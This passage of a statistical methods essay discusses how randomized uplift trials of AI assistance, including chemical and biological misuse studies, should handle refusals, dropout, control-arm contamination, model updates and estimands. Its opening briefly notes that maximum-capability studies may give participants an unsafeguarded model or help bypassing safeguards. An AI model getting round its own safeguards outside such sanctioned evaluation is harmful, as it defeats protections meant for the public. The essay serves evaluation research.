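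How to classify a model's refusal to help depends on the threat model. If the trial measures what the public could do with a safeguarded model, refusals are part of the model's effect, and the analysis uses the observed results of participants who encounter them. If the concern is an attacker who steals the model or bypasses its safeguards, a refusal means the trial is not delivering the specified treatment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests giving participants a version without safeguards, or help in bypassing them, when the aim is to measure the most a model can do. It also notes that a safeguarded model may give harmless but unhelpful answers. These are harder to find in a log than plain refusals.

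### Refusals before assignment

Some people decline to join a trial, and some programmers withhold particular tasks before randomization. These refusals change which people or tasks the trial studies, but they cannot make the arms less comparable, because they happen before assignment. METR encountered this when programmers declined to join a trial that would have required them to do some of their work without AI. If the people who decline are those who gain most from AI, the trial can still correctly estimate the effect for those who join, but that effect will be smaller than in the wider population.

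The trial team should record how many people it approached, how many were eligible, and how many declined and why. If the trial randomizes tasks rather than people, participants should submit their full task lists before assignment. If a programmer drops a task after learning that she must do it without AI, that is a post-assignment event, and the assignment may well be why she dropped it.

### Following up people who stop

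The least controversial measure is to keep collecting results from people who stop attending or stop using the AI. A treatment policy estimand requires those results, and ICH's account of the intention-to-treat principle includes following people up whether or not they adhere to the planned treatment. Follow-up is useful when the outcome is a score on a final test, because someone who stopped attending in week three can still take it. It adds less when the outcome is completion of a laboratory task that nobody can do at home, because the researchers already know that someone who stopped attending did not complete it.

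Follow-up also provides the reasons participants leave. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a clear withdrawal process, exit interviews and an analysis of withdrawals by arm. An attendance rule is a poor substitute for asking people why they left. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the Active Site trial, puts people who quit and people who attended fewer than 35 of 39 sessions in one group of 25. A team that plans to treat boredom, exams and hopelessness differently needs to record each participant's reason for leaving, preferably through an interviewer who does not know the participant's arm.

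### A run-in before randomization

In a run-in, which drug trials often use, all participants work under the same conditions for a while, and the researchers then randomize only those who remain. People who leave during the run-in cannot bias the comparison because they were never assigned to a group, and fewer people should drop out after randomization. If the question is about determined attackers, a run-in also makes the sample more like them.

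A run-in narrows the population studied. In the invented trial, a run-in without AI that removed everyone who would quit without it would leave only the always-stayers, and the trial could no longer detect any benefit from persistence. No run-in would sort people that accurately, but a long one moves the estimand toward the effect among always-stayers.

A run-in also uses up laboratory time and teaches participants skills that AI might otherwise have supplied. Giving everyone AI during the run-in would drive away people who dislike the tool, and participants later assigned to the control arm would know what help they were missing. A short course on using AI is a more modest option. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that giving such training to both arms may avoid the bias that would arise if the course inadvertently taught some biology to the AI arm alone.

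### Pay and other reasons to stay

Hourly pay encourages people to attend but gives them little reason to try. Bonuses for results encourage effort, but participants who no longer expect to succeed have less reason to stay. If more participants lose that expectation in the control arm than in the treatment arm, bonuses will widen the gap in dropout between the arms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests combining an hourly rate with bonuses for milestones, because many threat models involve highly motivated, persistent people.

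Bonuses also reward cheating. Paskov and colleagues note that incentives that imitate real motivation may tempt control participants to use AI, and that contamination may matter less when participants gain little from doing well. The control arm therefore needs the strictest supervision under the payment scheme that best imitates an attacker's motives.

Some measures that may keep dropout low have no equivalent for a real attacker, such as a coordinator who phones after every missed session or a large payment for attending to the end. If the question is how many more people would succeed after a release, these measures distort the answer because they change whether participants persist. If AI would have kept some people going, the measures may do the same in the control arm, and the trial will then understate uplift. If the question is about a determined attacker, the measures can reasonably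 stand in for his motivation, provided that they only keep participants working. A coordinator who also encourages stuck participants or suggests what to try next is supplying expertise.

Paying people for providing a result is safer than paying them for persisting with the task. A participant who has given up can receive a fee for the final test and an interview without pressure to resume work. This reduces missing data. It also leaves the quitting rate roughly unchanged, unless the prospect of the fee affects how hard people work.

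### Keeping AI out of the control arm

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that they expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in uplift trials than in drug trials, where control patients usually cannot get the drug. Interviewees suggested restricting laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and separating the arms by schedule or place of recruitment. These measures address contamination, in which a control participant uses AI herself, and what Paskov and colleagues call spillover, in which AI's advice reaches her indirectly, for instance through a friend in the other arm. Restricting laptops and websites in the laboratory does not stop her from using AI on a phone at home or getting its advice from a friend.

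Blocking can also remove too much. AI is now built into search engines, so a control arm with no AI may lose some ordinary search tools, which makes its "internet access" less like real internet access. If the estimand is what a release would add to the AI already available, a trial that blocks the other models estimates a different effect.

Since no block on AI is complete, researchers also need to find out how much participants used it anyway. The interviewees proposed an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. In the Active Site trial's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm reported occasional AI use, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Such a survey gives a minimum estimate of AI use, because some people will not admit to it, especially if they think their pay is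 at stake.

Excluding control participants who admit to cheating is a common response, and some of the practitioners recommended it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* permits exclusions if researchers register them in advance. Registration prevents a team from choosing exclusions to get the result it wants, but the comparison can still be biased in either direction, because the AI arm keeps the people who would have cheated in the control arm, and nobody knows who they are. The full analysis set should retain the participants who admit to cheating, and researchers should record the contamination so that an analysis can address it.

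### Fixing the model version

A developer can agree to keep one version of the model available for the whole trial. This keeps the treatment the same for everyone and lets other researchers know what the trial tested. Paskov and colleagues explain that if an update reaches all participants alike, the comparison between arms may still be sound, but the trial then estimates the effect of a changing system over a particular period. If only some participants get the update, the treatment is no longer the same for everyone in the AI arm. This risk is much greater in trials that last weeks or months than in those that last an afternoon.

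A long trial that freezes its assigned model may report after the developer has released a better one, and its result will then probably understate the new model's uplift. Freezing the assigned model also doesn't stop public models from improving. If a stronger chatbot is released during the trial, participants in both arms have a new reason to break the rules. A team that records when participants did their work can compare results from before and after the release, though in a small trial this comparison will seldom be conclusive.

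### Randomizing people, groups or tasks

Most uplift trials randomize people. This suits long tasks and lets the trial capture learning and persistence, but any difference in dropout between arms directly affects the comparison.

Randomizing tasks means that each participant does some with AI and some without. Differences in ability between participants then largely cancel out, so the trial needs fewer people, and if a participant leaves, the trial loses tasks from both arms. The design works best for many short, separate tasks, such as changes to software, and poorly for a single project lasting weeks. A participant may also apply what she learned from the AI to the tasks she must do without it, put those tasks off, or abandon them more readily.

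Randomizing whole classes or teams prevents most sharing between arms, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises matching the unit of randomization to the groups in which people share information. Randomizing groups reduces precision, however, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. Statisticians approximate the loss with the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per group and ρ is the correlation between members' results. With 200 people in 20 groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the trial is about as informative as one that randomizes 138 individuals.

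### Recruiting extra people

Teams often recruit extra participants to make up for expected dropout. This restores lost precision but does nothing about bias.

The usual adjustment for attrition can also leave a trial too small. Suppose that AI would raise the completion rate from 15% to 30% if nobody left. A trial needs about 118 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. A team that expects a fifth to leave might divide by 0.8 and recruit 148 per arm. But if people who leave count as failures, the rates become 12% and 24%, and the trial needs about 157 per arm. At the stricter 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for novel claims, it needs about 270. The paper's guideline on sample size does not mention attrition.

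### What current guidance asks for

None of the three main sources of advice on running uplift trials requires a stated estimand. Paskov and colleagues, who set out to collect experience rather than impose rules, identify nine challenges, including contamination, changes to the model and differences in participants' skill with AI. Attrition is not one of the nine, although the interviewers asked about drop-off and the team coded the transcripts for retention. The paper mentions attrition when discussing remedies, as a reason to reweight the results afterwards.

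*STREAM (ChemBio)* is mainly a standard for reporting benchmark tests, which score a model's own answers. An appendix offers provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends reporting any steps taken to limit non-compliance and contamination, what training participants received in using AI, and whether the model had safeguards. It has no item on dropout. For statistical principles such as handling missing data, it refers readers to ICH's 1998 guideline, not to the 2019 addendum that introduced estimands.

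*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the most detailed guidance, with 33 guidelines. It recommends that researchers track attrition by arm during the trial, with thresholds fixed in advance for reviewing or pausing it. They should also treat unequal dropout as a possible sign of harm and test whether the results depend on how they handled missing data. The paper recommends intention to treat for the main analysis and, as a "sensitivity check", estimating the effect among compliers, the people who would use AI if and only if assigned to it.

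That last phrase conflicts with ICH's terminology, which reserves "sensitivity analysis" for checking the assumptions behind an estimate of the same estimand. The effect among compliers is a different estimand, so the two effects can differ widely without either being wrong. The guidelines' own glossary says that they answer different questions.

The guidelines also recommend defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned AI for more than 80% of tasks. A numerical rule prevents arguments later, but this one measures how often people use the AI, not how much it contributes. Someone who asks one idle question per task counts as compliant, while someone who relies on the AI for only the two hardest tasks out of ten does not. In a misuse trial, recording use at the steps where people usually fail would be more informative.

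One example in the guidelines gets the direction of a bias wrong. In it, the control participants who find the tasks hardest drop out, "leaving a more skilled control group and inflating the apparent AI effect". A more skilled control group would make the AI effect look smaller. The effect could look larger if the researchers counted the dropouts as failures, but then the control group would still include them.

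The glossary defines an estimand and warns that researchers who don't specify one in advance can switch between effects after seeing the data. It refers readers to Guideline 1, which is about interpreting P values. Other guidelines require a primary outcome, a clear population and a registered analysis plan, all of which belong in an estimand, but none requires researchers to state how the chosen effect accounts for people who quit. A team could follow all 33 guidelines and register its full analysis without saying which effect its handling of dropouts estimates.

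## The effect of being given AI access, whatever participants then do

When researchers don't state their estimand, it is usually the effect of assignment itself. In the systematic review *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, the reviewers could work out how 125 trials had handled events after assignment, although only four had stated a strategy. In 96 of the 125 (77%), the researchers used the treatment policy strategy throughout.

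For an uplift trial, the treatment policy estimand is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] over everyone randomized, whether those assigned to AI used it every hour, ignored it or left early. The usual estimator compares the arms as assigned. In the invented trial, that comparison is 27% against 18%, a difference of 9 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5 (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 2.5).

ICH connects this estimand with the intention-to-treat principle, which requires researchers to analyze everyone as assigned and to keep collecting results from people who depart from the plan. The follow-up is hard because those people may stop answering emails. A team can then analyze participants "as assigned" and still lack results for, say, a third of them.

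### When a quitter's result is known

Suppose the outcome is "completed the task in the study by the last day". Someone who permanently leaves the study without completing the task has not achieved this outcome, so counting her as a failure records what happened. The composite strategy then gives the same answer as the treatment policy strategy.

The two strategies can give different results if someone succeeds and then leaves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the 25 people who left the Active Site trial early or missed too many sessions as "non-completers". The counts imply that they kept credit for tasks they had already finished. In the AI arm, 53 of 77 people succeeded at cell culture, and 51 of them met the attendance rule. In the internet arm, 42 of 76 succeeded, and 40 of them met it. A strict composite that counted the other four successes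 as failures would lower the success rate from 69% to 66% with AI and from 55% to 53% without it. The strategies could differ much more in a trial where people leave because they have finished, so a composite should count quitting as failure only when it happens before success.

For other outcomes, calling a quitter a failure is an assumption:

- **A quality score.** Someone who leaves before the final test might have scored 20 or 60. Nobody knows, and a zero is the researchers' choice.
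- **Time taken.** A quitter may finish later, in which case her time is missing. If she never finishes, no time exists, and ICH notes that a treatment policy strategy generally can't handle events that rule out a later value. Researchers could give her the maximum time allowed, but that is a composite.
- **Success anywhere.** An attacker does not have to succeed on a research team's premises. Someone who abandons a computer task in the study might complete it at home.

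Better records can replace some of these assumptions with data. ICH gives the example of a patient recorded as "lost to follow-up" who had stopped treatment because it wasn't working. An exit interview can similarly reveal that a participant quit because they saw no hope of succeeding.

The score assigned to participants who quit can by itself create a difference between arms. Suppose AI has no effect on the quality of people's work, and those who stay average 50 out of 100 in both arms. If 20% quit with AI and 40% quit without it, and every quitter gets zero, the averages are 40 and 30. The 10-point gap comes entirely from retention. Higher retention may be a real benefit of AI, but a reader who takes the score as a measure of quality will wrongly conclude that AI improved people's work.

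For drug trials, Fleming, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies*, accept composite outcomes that include death or amputation, which are bad in themselves, but reject those that count stopping treatment as a failure. This is partly because a drug could then appear effective merely because it is easier to keep taking. Patients may also keep benefiting after they stop. Similarly, someone who stops using a chatbot in week two may finish the task with what she learned from it, so researchers should not count her as a failure for stopping.

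### Worst-case bounds

If the outcome is success anywhere by the deadline, the invented trial has 20 unknown results in the AI arm and 40 in the control arm. The simplest approach is to consider every possible combination of these results. The success rate in the AI arm is 27% if all 20 quitters failed and 47% if all succeeded. In the control arm, it is between 18% and 58%. The difference is therefore between 27 − 58 = −31 and 47 − 18 = +29 percentage points.

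In general, let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of the AI and control arms known to have succeeded, and let m₁ and m₀ be the shares with missing results. The difference must lie between s₁ − (s₀ + m₀) and (s₁ + m₁) − s₀. This range is m₁ + m₀ wide, which is 60 points here. A larger trial with the same dropout rates would have equally wide bounds, and its researchers would still have to allow for chance.

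The bounds can be wide even when dropout is moderate. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, work through an example with about 21% of outcomes missing and a true effect of 17 points, where the worst-case bounds run from −7 to 35. They then derive narrower bounds from assumptions that researchers may be able to defend. One is that people with missing outcomes do no better than similar people in the same arm whose outcomes are known. Another is that only some people left for reasons related to the outcome, and that the others who left would have done as well as those who stayed.

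The table applies these assumptions to the invented trial.

| Assumption about quitters | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% to 47% | 18% to 58% | −31 to +29 |
| They do no better than stayers in their arm | 27% to 34% | 18% to 30% | −3 to +16 |
| At most half left for reasons related to success; the rest resemble stayers | 30% to 40% | 24% to 44% | −14 to +16 |
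| Both | 30% to 34% | 24% to 30% | 0 to +10 |

The assumption that quitters do no better than participants who stay can fail for an unusual reason in a trial of AI access. A control participant may leave because she wants to use a chatbot, and then finish the task at home more easily than the people who stayed. The "at most half" assumption relies on evidence from exit interviews, which is another reason to conduct them.

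### Filling in missing results

Most analysts want a single estimate, and they usually get one by assuming that outcomes are missing at random. This assumption requires only that, among people with the same recorded history, those with missing outcomes would have done as well on average as those with known outcomes. The history might include a person's arm, prior experience and progress so far. Despite its name, the assumption allows some people to be much more likely to leave than others.

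If nothing but the arm were recorded, analysts would assume that quitters succeed as often as stayers, 34% of the time with AI and 30% without it, and would estimate a difference of 3.75 points. That assumption could be far off. In the invented trial's hidden strata, only 10% of quitters in the AI arm and 7.5% in the control arm would have succeeded had they persisted. Richer records would help, but as Rubinstein and colleagues point out, no test can establish whether outcomes are missing at random, because it would need the missing outcomes.

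Multiple imputation is a common way to apply the assumption. Rehal, Best and colleagues (2025), in *Using off-treatment sequential multiple imputation for binary outcomes to address intercurrent events*, describe the procedure for outcomes that are either success or failure:

1. Fit a model that predicts success from the recorded history, using people whose results are known.
2. Draw a plausible set of values for the model's coefficients, to reflect uncertainty about them, and use it to give each person with a missing result a probability of success.
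3. Fill in each missing result at random according to that probability. Someone with a 20% chance gets a success about one time in five.
4. Repeat the second and third steps to create several complete datasets. Rehal and colleagues used 25.
5. Estimate the effect in each dataset and combine the results.

The combined estimate is the average of the estimates from the M imputed datasets. Its variance is the average within-dataset variance plus (1 + 1/M) times the variance between the estimates. The second term accounts for uncertainty about the missing results. Filling in each missing result only once and treating it as real data would make the confidence interval too narrow.

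An imputation model for a treatment policy estimand also has to account for quitting. *Pattern-Based Sequential Multiple Imputation for Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the common approach treats people with similar histories alike, whether or not they stopped treatment, even though results are more likely to be missing after someone stops. The model is therefore fitted mainly to data from people who continued, and it fills in quitters' missing results as if they had continued too. This shifts the estimate toward what it would have been if nobody had quit, although the analysis is meant to include the effects of quitting.

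A better source is people who quit but whose results were still collected. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial trace half of the quitters after the deadline and find that 1 of 10 from the AI arm and 2 of 20 from the control arm completed the task elsewhere. If the untraced quitters succeeded at the same rate as the traced ones, the totals are 29% with AI and 22% without it, a difference of 7 points. A model that ignored quitting would give 31% and 25%. Tracing half of the quitters also narrows the worst-case bounds to between −12 and +18 points, without any assumptions.

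Rehal and colleagues tested several such models on simulated arthritis trials, most of them with 250 patients per arm. They preferred a simple model that adds an indicator for whether the patient had stopped treatment. It worked well only when researchers had observed at least half of the results from after patients stopped. Researchers who lose touch with nearly everyone who quits an uplift trial can't use this method, however many datasets they generate. The invented trial barely meets the one-half threshold, and its imputed results for the AI arm still depend on a single success among ten people.

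### Tipping points

Nobody can verify the assumption about missing results, so researchers should use a tipping-point analysis to find out how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Fletcher, Hefting and colleagues (2022), in *Marking 2-Years of New Thinking in Clinical Trials*, give this as an example of a sensitivity analysis in ICH's sense.

In the invented trial, let q₁ and q₀ be the percentages of quitters in the AI and control arms who succeed elsewhere. Quitters make up 20% of the AI arm and 40% of the control arm, so the difference in success rates, in percentage points, is 9 + 0.2q₁ − 0.4q₀.

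| Quitters who succeed, AI arm | 0% of control quitters succeed | 10% succeed | 20% succeed | 30% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| 10% | 11 | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| 20% | 13 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 30% | 15 | 11 | 7 | 3 |

If none of the people who quit the AI arm succeed, the difference disappears once 9 of the 40 control quitters (22.5%) do. If quitters in both arms succeed at the same rate, that rate has to reach 45%. Only 30% of the people who stayed in the control arm succeeded, so the first scenario is unlikely and the second is hard to believe.

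For scores, analysts usually start with imputed values and add or subtract a penalty. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes a two-way version for the evoke and evoke+ trials, in which the penalties can differ between groups of patients. The conclusion may tip when statistical significance disappears or, at a larger penalty, when the estimate reaches zero. In a simulated example in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, significance disappears if the missing patients in the treatment group did about 4.7 points worse than predicted, and the estimate reaches zero at 7.2 points. Responders and non-responders differed by 4 to 6 points on observed characteristics, so an error of 4.7 points would be ordinary.

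To test a safety claim that uplift is below a threshold, analysts should assume better outcomes for the missing people in the AI arm, whereas to test a claim that a drug works, they assume worse outcomes for the missing patients in the drug arm. Suppose the invented trial had 2,000 people per arm and the same percentages. With quitters counted as failures, the confidence interval would run from about 6.4 to 11.6 points, below a threshold of 15. But if 68 of the 400 AI quitters (17%) succeeded elsewhere and no control quitters did, the upper limit would reach 15. That success rate is half the rate among people who stayed in the AI arm, and the developer would need a good reason to believe that quitters succeeded less often than that.

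### Unequal loss in two AI trials

These calculations are needed for a recent trial that took AI away from people, because dropout differed between its arms. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. In the 14-day arm, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) completed the final survey, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the one-day arm. Zhao and colleagues had chosen a one-day control, rather than no deactivation, partly to keep dropout similar. The difference in bonuses for complying, $80 in the 14-day arm and $5.71 in the one-day arm, may have made dropout less similar.

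They handled the missing answers with full-information maximum likelihood. This method fits the model to every survey that each person completed, without filling in the missing ones, so someone who answered two surveys and then left still contributes those two. It relies on the missing-at-random assumption. The researchers had registered a simpler intention-to-treat comparison of the first and last surveys, and they disclosed the change. They also ran a version of that comparison that gives extra weight to finishers who resemble the people who left, and the estimates were similar. This is useful evidence that the choice of model mattered little, but weaker evidence about whether dropout biased the results, because weighting also assumes that the recorded characteristics account for who left.

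Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day arm than in the one-day arm (P = 0.028). About 26% of the one-day arm is missing from the final survey. In a rough tipping-point calculation that treats the estimate as if it came from that survey alone, the effect would be zero if the missing people were 0.39 standard deviations less lonely than the model assumes and the assumption held in the 14-day arm. The direction of the finding is therefore fairly robust to dropout, but a discrepancy of only about 0.04 standard deviations would make it statistically insignificant.

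The other trial tested Medly, an AI tutor, in English secondary schools. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, report that 929 students took the first test and 644 took the second. The control arm lost 33.2% of its students between the tests, and the AI arm lost 27.7%. Students assigned to Medly scored 2.56 marks higher out of 35, after adjustment for their first score (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.73).

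Harrison and colleagues call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It keeps students in their assigned arms, including those who barely used the tutor, but leaves out the 285 who missed the second test. For the result to apply to all 929, the missing students would have to resemble tested students in the same arm with similar first scores. Without that assumption, the difference could be anywhere from roughly −9 to +12 marks in the worst cases. The missing AI students would have to score about 9 marks below what that assumption predicts to remove the effect, and about 5 marks below to bring the lower confidence limit to zero. This result is more robust than the one on loneliness, despite the heavier dropout, because the effect is larger relative to its uncertainty.

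An earlier report on the Medly trial also compared the control arm with users who met higher and higher activity cutoffs, and the estimates grew with each cutoff. Harrison and colleagues do not treat those estimates as causal, because students who answer many practice questions may be more motivated.

### Capability and willingness

One objection to the treatment policy estimand is that it combines how much AI can help people with how they choose to use it. A small effect could mean that the model helped little, or that it greatly helped the few participants who used it properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that participants often use AI less than expected, according to researchers who ran uplift studies. Some of these researchers had also seen participants rely on AI too much, which affects the result as well.

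Fleming and colleagues reply that the mixture is the effect people need to know about, because patients outside a trial also stop taking drugs and add other treatments. They also distrust estimates of the "true" effect under perfect use, because those estimates depend on untestable assumptions. Their reply is convincing for the release question but doesn't help much when the concern is a determined attacker.

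The estimand also depends on the trial's dropout rate. *Defining Clinical Trial Estimands* notes that the treatment policy strategy is close to the effect of being prescribed a treatment, but does not account for differences between trials and ordinary practice. If an awkward timetable caused a third of the people who stayed in each arm of the invented trial to drop out, regardless of skill, the success rates would fall to 18% and 12%. The difference would be 6 points instead of 9, with the same people and the same model. Two trials can therefore produce different estimates of the effect of AI access because one had more convenient hours.

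Fleming and colleagues recommend better trials rather than a different estimand. They would randomize people as close as possible to the start of treatment and follow everyone to the end unless they withdraw consent. They make a few exceptions for interruptions unrelated to the treatment or to anyone's knowledge of the assignment, such as the war that disrupted trial sites in Ukraine. An exam timetable would qualify only if the assigned arm did not affect who left because of it. Participants in an uplift trial know which arm they are in, so their assignment could affect who leaves.

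They give the same advice for non-inferiority trials, the closest parallel to a claim of low uplift. They recommend setting targets in advance for retention, adherence and crossover between arms, monitoring them during the trial, and keeping the as-assigned comparison as the main analysis. This works if the trial meets its targets, but if it misses one, the comparison is diluted.

One such target follows from the worst-case formula. When the two arms have equal numbers of known successes, the upper bound on uplift is the share of the AI arm whose results are missing. If the outcome can't be measured for people who leave, a developer that wants to rule out an uplift of 10 percentage points would therefore need to keep missing results below 10% of the AI arm, and lower still to allow for chance.

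## The effect among people who would stay or would use the AI

Comparing only the participants who stayed can misstate the effect among always-stayers, the people who would stay in either arm. A team worried about a determined attacker may still want to make this comparison, because the treatment policy effect includes people who gave up or ignored the AI. In the invented trial, 27 of the 80 people who stayed in the AI arm succeeded (33.75%), as did 18 of the 60 who stayed in the control arm (30%), a difference of 3.75 percentage points. The true effect among always-stayers is 10 points.

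The error arises because AI kept 20 weaker participants in the trial. They make up a quarter of the AI arm's stayers and succeed only 15% of the time, which lowers the success rate among stayers in that arm to 33.75%, compared with 40% for always-stayers alone. Their counterparts in the control arm quit, so only always-stayers remain there.

A per-protocol analysis whose rules depend on attendance or use compares people according to something that happened after assignment. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) explain that such a comparison has no valid causal interpretation unless that event was as good as random, given the arm and people's recorded traits, which is rarely true of quitting a hard task.

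The bias can reverse the sign of an effect. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives an example in which a drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. Among patients who would survive with or without it, the drug also improves quality of life by 200 points. Yet survivors average 700 points with the drug and 750 without it, so a comparison of survivors makes the drug look harmful. The two groups of survivors contain different people because the drug keeps some frail patients alive and kills some healthier ones.

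### Principal strata

The hidden groups in the invented trial are principal strata, a concept Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002. Each participant has two potential outcomes for staying, just as she has two for success. S(1) is 1 if she would stay when assigned to AI and 0 if she would quit. S(0) is defined the same way for assignment to control. The percentages are from the invented trial.

| | Would stay without AI, S(0) = 1 | Would quit without AI, S(0) = 0 |
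|---|---|---|
| **Would stay with AI, S(1) = 1** | Always-stayers (60%) | Stay only with AI (20%) |
| **Would quit with AI, S(1) = 0** | Stay only without AI (0%) | Quit in either arm (20%) |

Assignment determines which of the two values researchers see but does not change either one. A person's stratum is therefore unaffected by assignment, like her age or prior experience, so randomization balances it between the arms. The effect among always-stayers is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = 1], which compares the same kind of people with and without AI.

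The version of the ICH addendum published by the European Medicines Agency warns against confusing a principal stratum with the people who actually had an intercurrent event. The people who quit the AI arm often differ from those who quit the control arm. In the invented trial, everyone who quits the AI arm would have quit in the control arm too, but half of those who quit the control arm would have stayed with AI.

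For some outcomes, an effect exists only for always-stayers. Someone who quits never produces a final report, so there is nothing to grade. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes are Truncated*, argue that such an outcome is not missing, because there is no hidden value to recover. Imputation would assign a grade to a report that does not exist.

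### Trimming bounds

Researchers cannot tell which of the 80 people who stayed in the AI arm are always-stayers, but they can work out how many there are and consider every possible set of that size. Zhang and Rubin developed bounds of this kind, and Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, derived a version for evaluating job training.

Lee's version needs an assumption called monotonicity, which here means that AI never causes anyone to quit who would otherwise have stayed. In symbols, S(1) ≥ S(0) for everyone, so the "stay only without AI" cell is empty. The calculation then has five steps:

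1. Everyone who stayed in the control arm would also have stayed with AI. All 60 are therefore always-stayers, and their success rate without AI is 18/60, or 30%.
2. Randomization puts about the same number of always-stayers in each arm. About 60 of the AI arm's 80 stayers are therefore always-stayers, and the other 20 stayed only because they had AI.
3. At most, always-stayers account for all 27 successes in the AI arm, a rate of 27/60, or 45%.
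4. At least, the other 20 people all succeeded and always-stayers account for the remaining 7 successes, a rate of 7/60, or 11.7%.
5. Subtracting 30% from each rate gives an effect between −18.3 and +15 points.

The true effect of 10 points lies within this range, but so do large negative effects.

When the outcome is a score, researchers trim a share (r₁ − r₀)/r₁ of the AI arm's stayers, where r₁ and r₀ are the shares of people who stay in the AI and control arms. Here that share is a quarter. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter and averaging the rest gives the highest possible mean for always-stayers, and removing the highest-scoring quarter gives the lowest. Subtracting the control arm's mean from each gives the bounds on the effect. Lee proves that no narrower bounds are possible without further information or assumptions.

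The amount to trim depends on the difference in dropout between the arms, whereas worst-case bounds depend on total dropout. Lee applied the method to Job Corps, an American program that trains disadvantaged young people. Researchers can observe wages only for people with jobs, and the program affected who had a job. Ninety weeks after assignment, about 54% of wages were missing, but the trimming bounds put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%, because nearly equal shares of the two groups were working. After four years, the trimming method ruled out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%, with an allowance for chance, while the worst-case bounds ran from −75% to 80%.

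If dropout is equal in the two arms and monotonicity holds, nothing needs trimming, and comparing the people who stayed is valid. Equal dropout alone is not enough, since AI might keep ten people in the trial and drive ten others away. As a partial check, Lee suggests comparing the baseline traits of the people who stayed in each arm. If monotonicity holds, these traits should match apart from chance differences. The check can miss a violation if the people AI retains and the people it drives away have similar traits.

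A developer that wants to show low uplift needs the upper bound. In the invented trial, this is the 9-point treatment policy effect divided by the 60% share of always-stayers, or 15 points. The bound is an estimate, and with 100 people per arm, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 35 points. Calculating the bound requires only retention and results by arm, which a trial like the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks) can provide.

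### What narrows the bounds

One can also assume that always-stayers do at least as well, in a given arm, as the other people who stay there, an assumption statisticians call stochastic dominance. In the invented trial, always-stayers would then succeed with AI at least 33.75% of the time, the average for everyone who stayed in the AI arm. This raises the lower bound from −18.3 to +3.75 points and leaves the upper bound at 15.

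The new lower bound equals the naive comparison of people who stayed. *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"* (Imai, 2008) shows that this holds in general. If both assumptions hold, the naive comparison equals or understates the effect among always-stayers, so a developer that cites a small difference among people who stayed as reassurance is citing the smallest effect consistent with its data.

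Dominance is plausible when people quit because they are struggling. It can fail when able people leave the control arm because they have better uses for their time, but would stay in the AI arm because AI makes the work quick enough.

Baseline information can narrow the bounds without assuming dominance. Suppose a test before assignment divides each arm of the invented trial into 50 high scorers and 50 low scorers. Among the high scorers, 48 stay with AI and 22 of them succeed, while 45 stay without it. Among the low scorers, 32 stay with AI and 5 of them succeed, while 15 stay without it. Only three of the high scorers who stay with AI are not always-stayers, so at least 19 of the 22 who succeed are always-stayers. The five low scorers who succeed could all be people who are not always-stayers. The minimum number of successes among always-stayers therefore rises from 7 to 19, which raises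 the lower bound on the effect to +1.7 points.

The upper bound does not change, because all 27 successes could still belong to always-stayers. With a success-or-failure outcome, a baseline test lowers the upper bound only if one of the groups it defines has more successes with AI than always-stayers. That is unlikely when the task is hard. Such a test is therefore more useful for showing that AI helps than for showing that it helps very little.

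Researchers could learn more from a better predictor of staying. In Rubin's example, patients' quality of life before treatment separates the four strata completely, so the correct effect of 200 points can be read directly from the data. Weaker predictors can also yield a single estimate if researchers accept further assumptions, as *Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Effects by Principal Stratification With Outcomes Truncated* shows for outcomes that include success or failure. One common assumption is that the predictor is related to success only through the stratum. The test scores above violate this assumption, because if always-stayers and people who stay only with AI each had the same success rate in both score groups, the counts would imply a negative success rate for the latter.

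Teams should therefore measure persistence as well as skill before assignment. A record of finishing long projects, or the time a person spends on a tedious warm-up exercise, may be a better predictor of staying in the trial than a biology quiz score.

### If AI drives some people away

Monotonicity is easy to doubt in an uplift trial. A model that refuses requests or gives confident wrong answers may frustrate someone who would have worked patiently through textbooks. Others may lose interest when the AI does all the work for them. Lee describes a similar possibility in Job Corps, where career advice might lead some people to take jobs and others to leave work and return to school.

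The data can contradict monotonicity but never confirm it. If more people leave the AI arm than the control arm, by more than chance would explain, AI must have caused some people to leave. If fewer leave, as in the invented trial, AI may still have caused some people to leave while retaining a larger number who would otherwise have left.

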